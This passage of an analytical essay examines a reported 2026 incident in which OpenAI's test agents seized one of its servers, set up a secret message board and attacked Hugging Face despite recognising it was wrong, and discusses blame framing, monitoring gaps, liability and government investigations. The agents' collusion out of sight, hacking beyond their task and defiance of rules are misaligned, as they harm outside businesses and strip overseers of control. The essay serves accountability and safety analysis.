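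He also explains how OpenAI could receive several warnings without understanding them. A researcher who read one agent's transcript would see odd behaviour in a single task. The security team saw suspicious network traffic, and the engineers who ran the server saw it crash. Each group dealt with its own part of the problem, and once the server was working again, the company treated the repair as a reason to carry on.

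Singh compares this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, until each decision to go ahead became a reason to accept the next problem. Singh recommends that OpenAI's safety team should have to approve any restart after an incident, with the power to refuse, and that the company should write down its reasons.

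Kapoor and Narayanan tried to settle the argument between two groups of experts. Many cybersecurity professionals thought that OpenAI had neglected basic precautions. Many people in AI safety saw the incident as a crisis of alignment, which would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan largely side with the security professionals about this incident and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they don't think that 30-year-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They ask for new research, tools that make the known methods easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them.

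Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. That is in tension with the claim by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues that there is no evidence these agents were uncontrollable. Both can be right if the second claim is only about July. OpenAI eventually switched the agents off, and it now reports that monitoring their written reasoning, which it wasn't doing during the tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

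The difference will matter more in future cases. If known precautions would have stopped the attack, a court can find OpenAI careless for not taking them. But if an agent in 2028 gets past every known precaution, a victim who has to prove carelessness might lose, even though the company built the agent and chose to run it. People who think control is unsolved therefore have a stronger reason than their critics to want strict liability, which wouldn't require that proof.

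### The same week told three ways

A writer can describe what happened after the restart with only the agents as actors:

> On 8 July, AI agents facing impossible tasks set up a secret message board. By 11 July hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was wrong.

Or with only the company:

On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, two days after finding that agents had taken control of one of its servers. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning, and it did not connect its tests with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

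Or with both:

When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders handling the incident didn't know that earlier agents had been exchanging messages. The next day, agents given impossible tasks set up a new message board. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and did it anyway, while nobody was monitoring their reasoning.

All three are accurate. The first is the most exciting and includes a fact the second leaves out, that the agents knew the rule and broke it. Anyone planning another test needs to know this, because it means written instructions aren't enough. But the first version gives no hint of why the agents had impossible tasks or why nobody stopped them. A reader would probably conclude that the remedy is better-behaved agents, and might not think of blaming anyone. In the experiments on wording and blame, people blamed a developer that had skipped safety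 tests, but only after the story had mentioned one.

The company-only version makes clear who is to blame and suggests easy remedies, such as turning on the monitoring and requiring approval for a restart. But it doesn't explain why a test of hacking skills led to an attack on another business, and a reader could easily imagine that an employee had typed in the wrong address. Someone who knew only this version might also approve the next test because its instructions were well written.

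The third version is slightly longer but loses none of this. Including the agents doesn't make OpenAI look better. If anything, the company looks worse for restarting tests with agents that behave like this. Goedecke makes a similar point by imagining that overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face. Nobody would need to prove that the interns lacked minds before blaming OpenAI. He also calls the two questions "entirely unrelated", which is too strong, because what the interns were like would matter a great deal if their manager had caught them doing something similar the week before.

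Most people don't have room for three sentences, especially in a headline, but "OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face" names both the company and its agents in five words.

### Where the investigations stand

Officials still scrutinised OpenAI, whatever effect the headlines had on readers. In late August the Alabama attorney general's office sent the company a subpoena, as Axios reported, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley sent 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called it reckless to have continued testing after staff had detected the behaviour. Hawley held only the company responsible, though he had presumably seen the word "rogue" in the coverage.

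By 3 November, the list compiled by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues also included the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Montana and Florida. California's attorney general had served an investigative subpoena, and Florida's had asked a court for a temporary injunction. The list includes no findings or penalties so far.

So the word "rogue" did not stop people from blaming OpenAI, but it could still affect how much they blame the company. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues complain that much of the public discussion of these inquiries has taken up the word, and an investigator who thinks of the attack as an escape may ask fewer questions about the restart. OpenAI would have trouble using the word as a formal defence in a California lawsuit over the damage, since AB 316 forbids a company to argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously.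 It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but the warnings of May, June and early July would be the strongest evidence against that argument.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible. The company never released the model, and calling it a tool wouldn't close this gap in the law.

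The American subpoenas may be more useful than another technical report because they can be used to obtain the messages in which people at OpenAI discussed the alerts and decided to resume the tests. So far, the public has seen far less of those people's reasoning than of the agents' reasoning.
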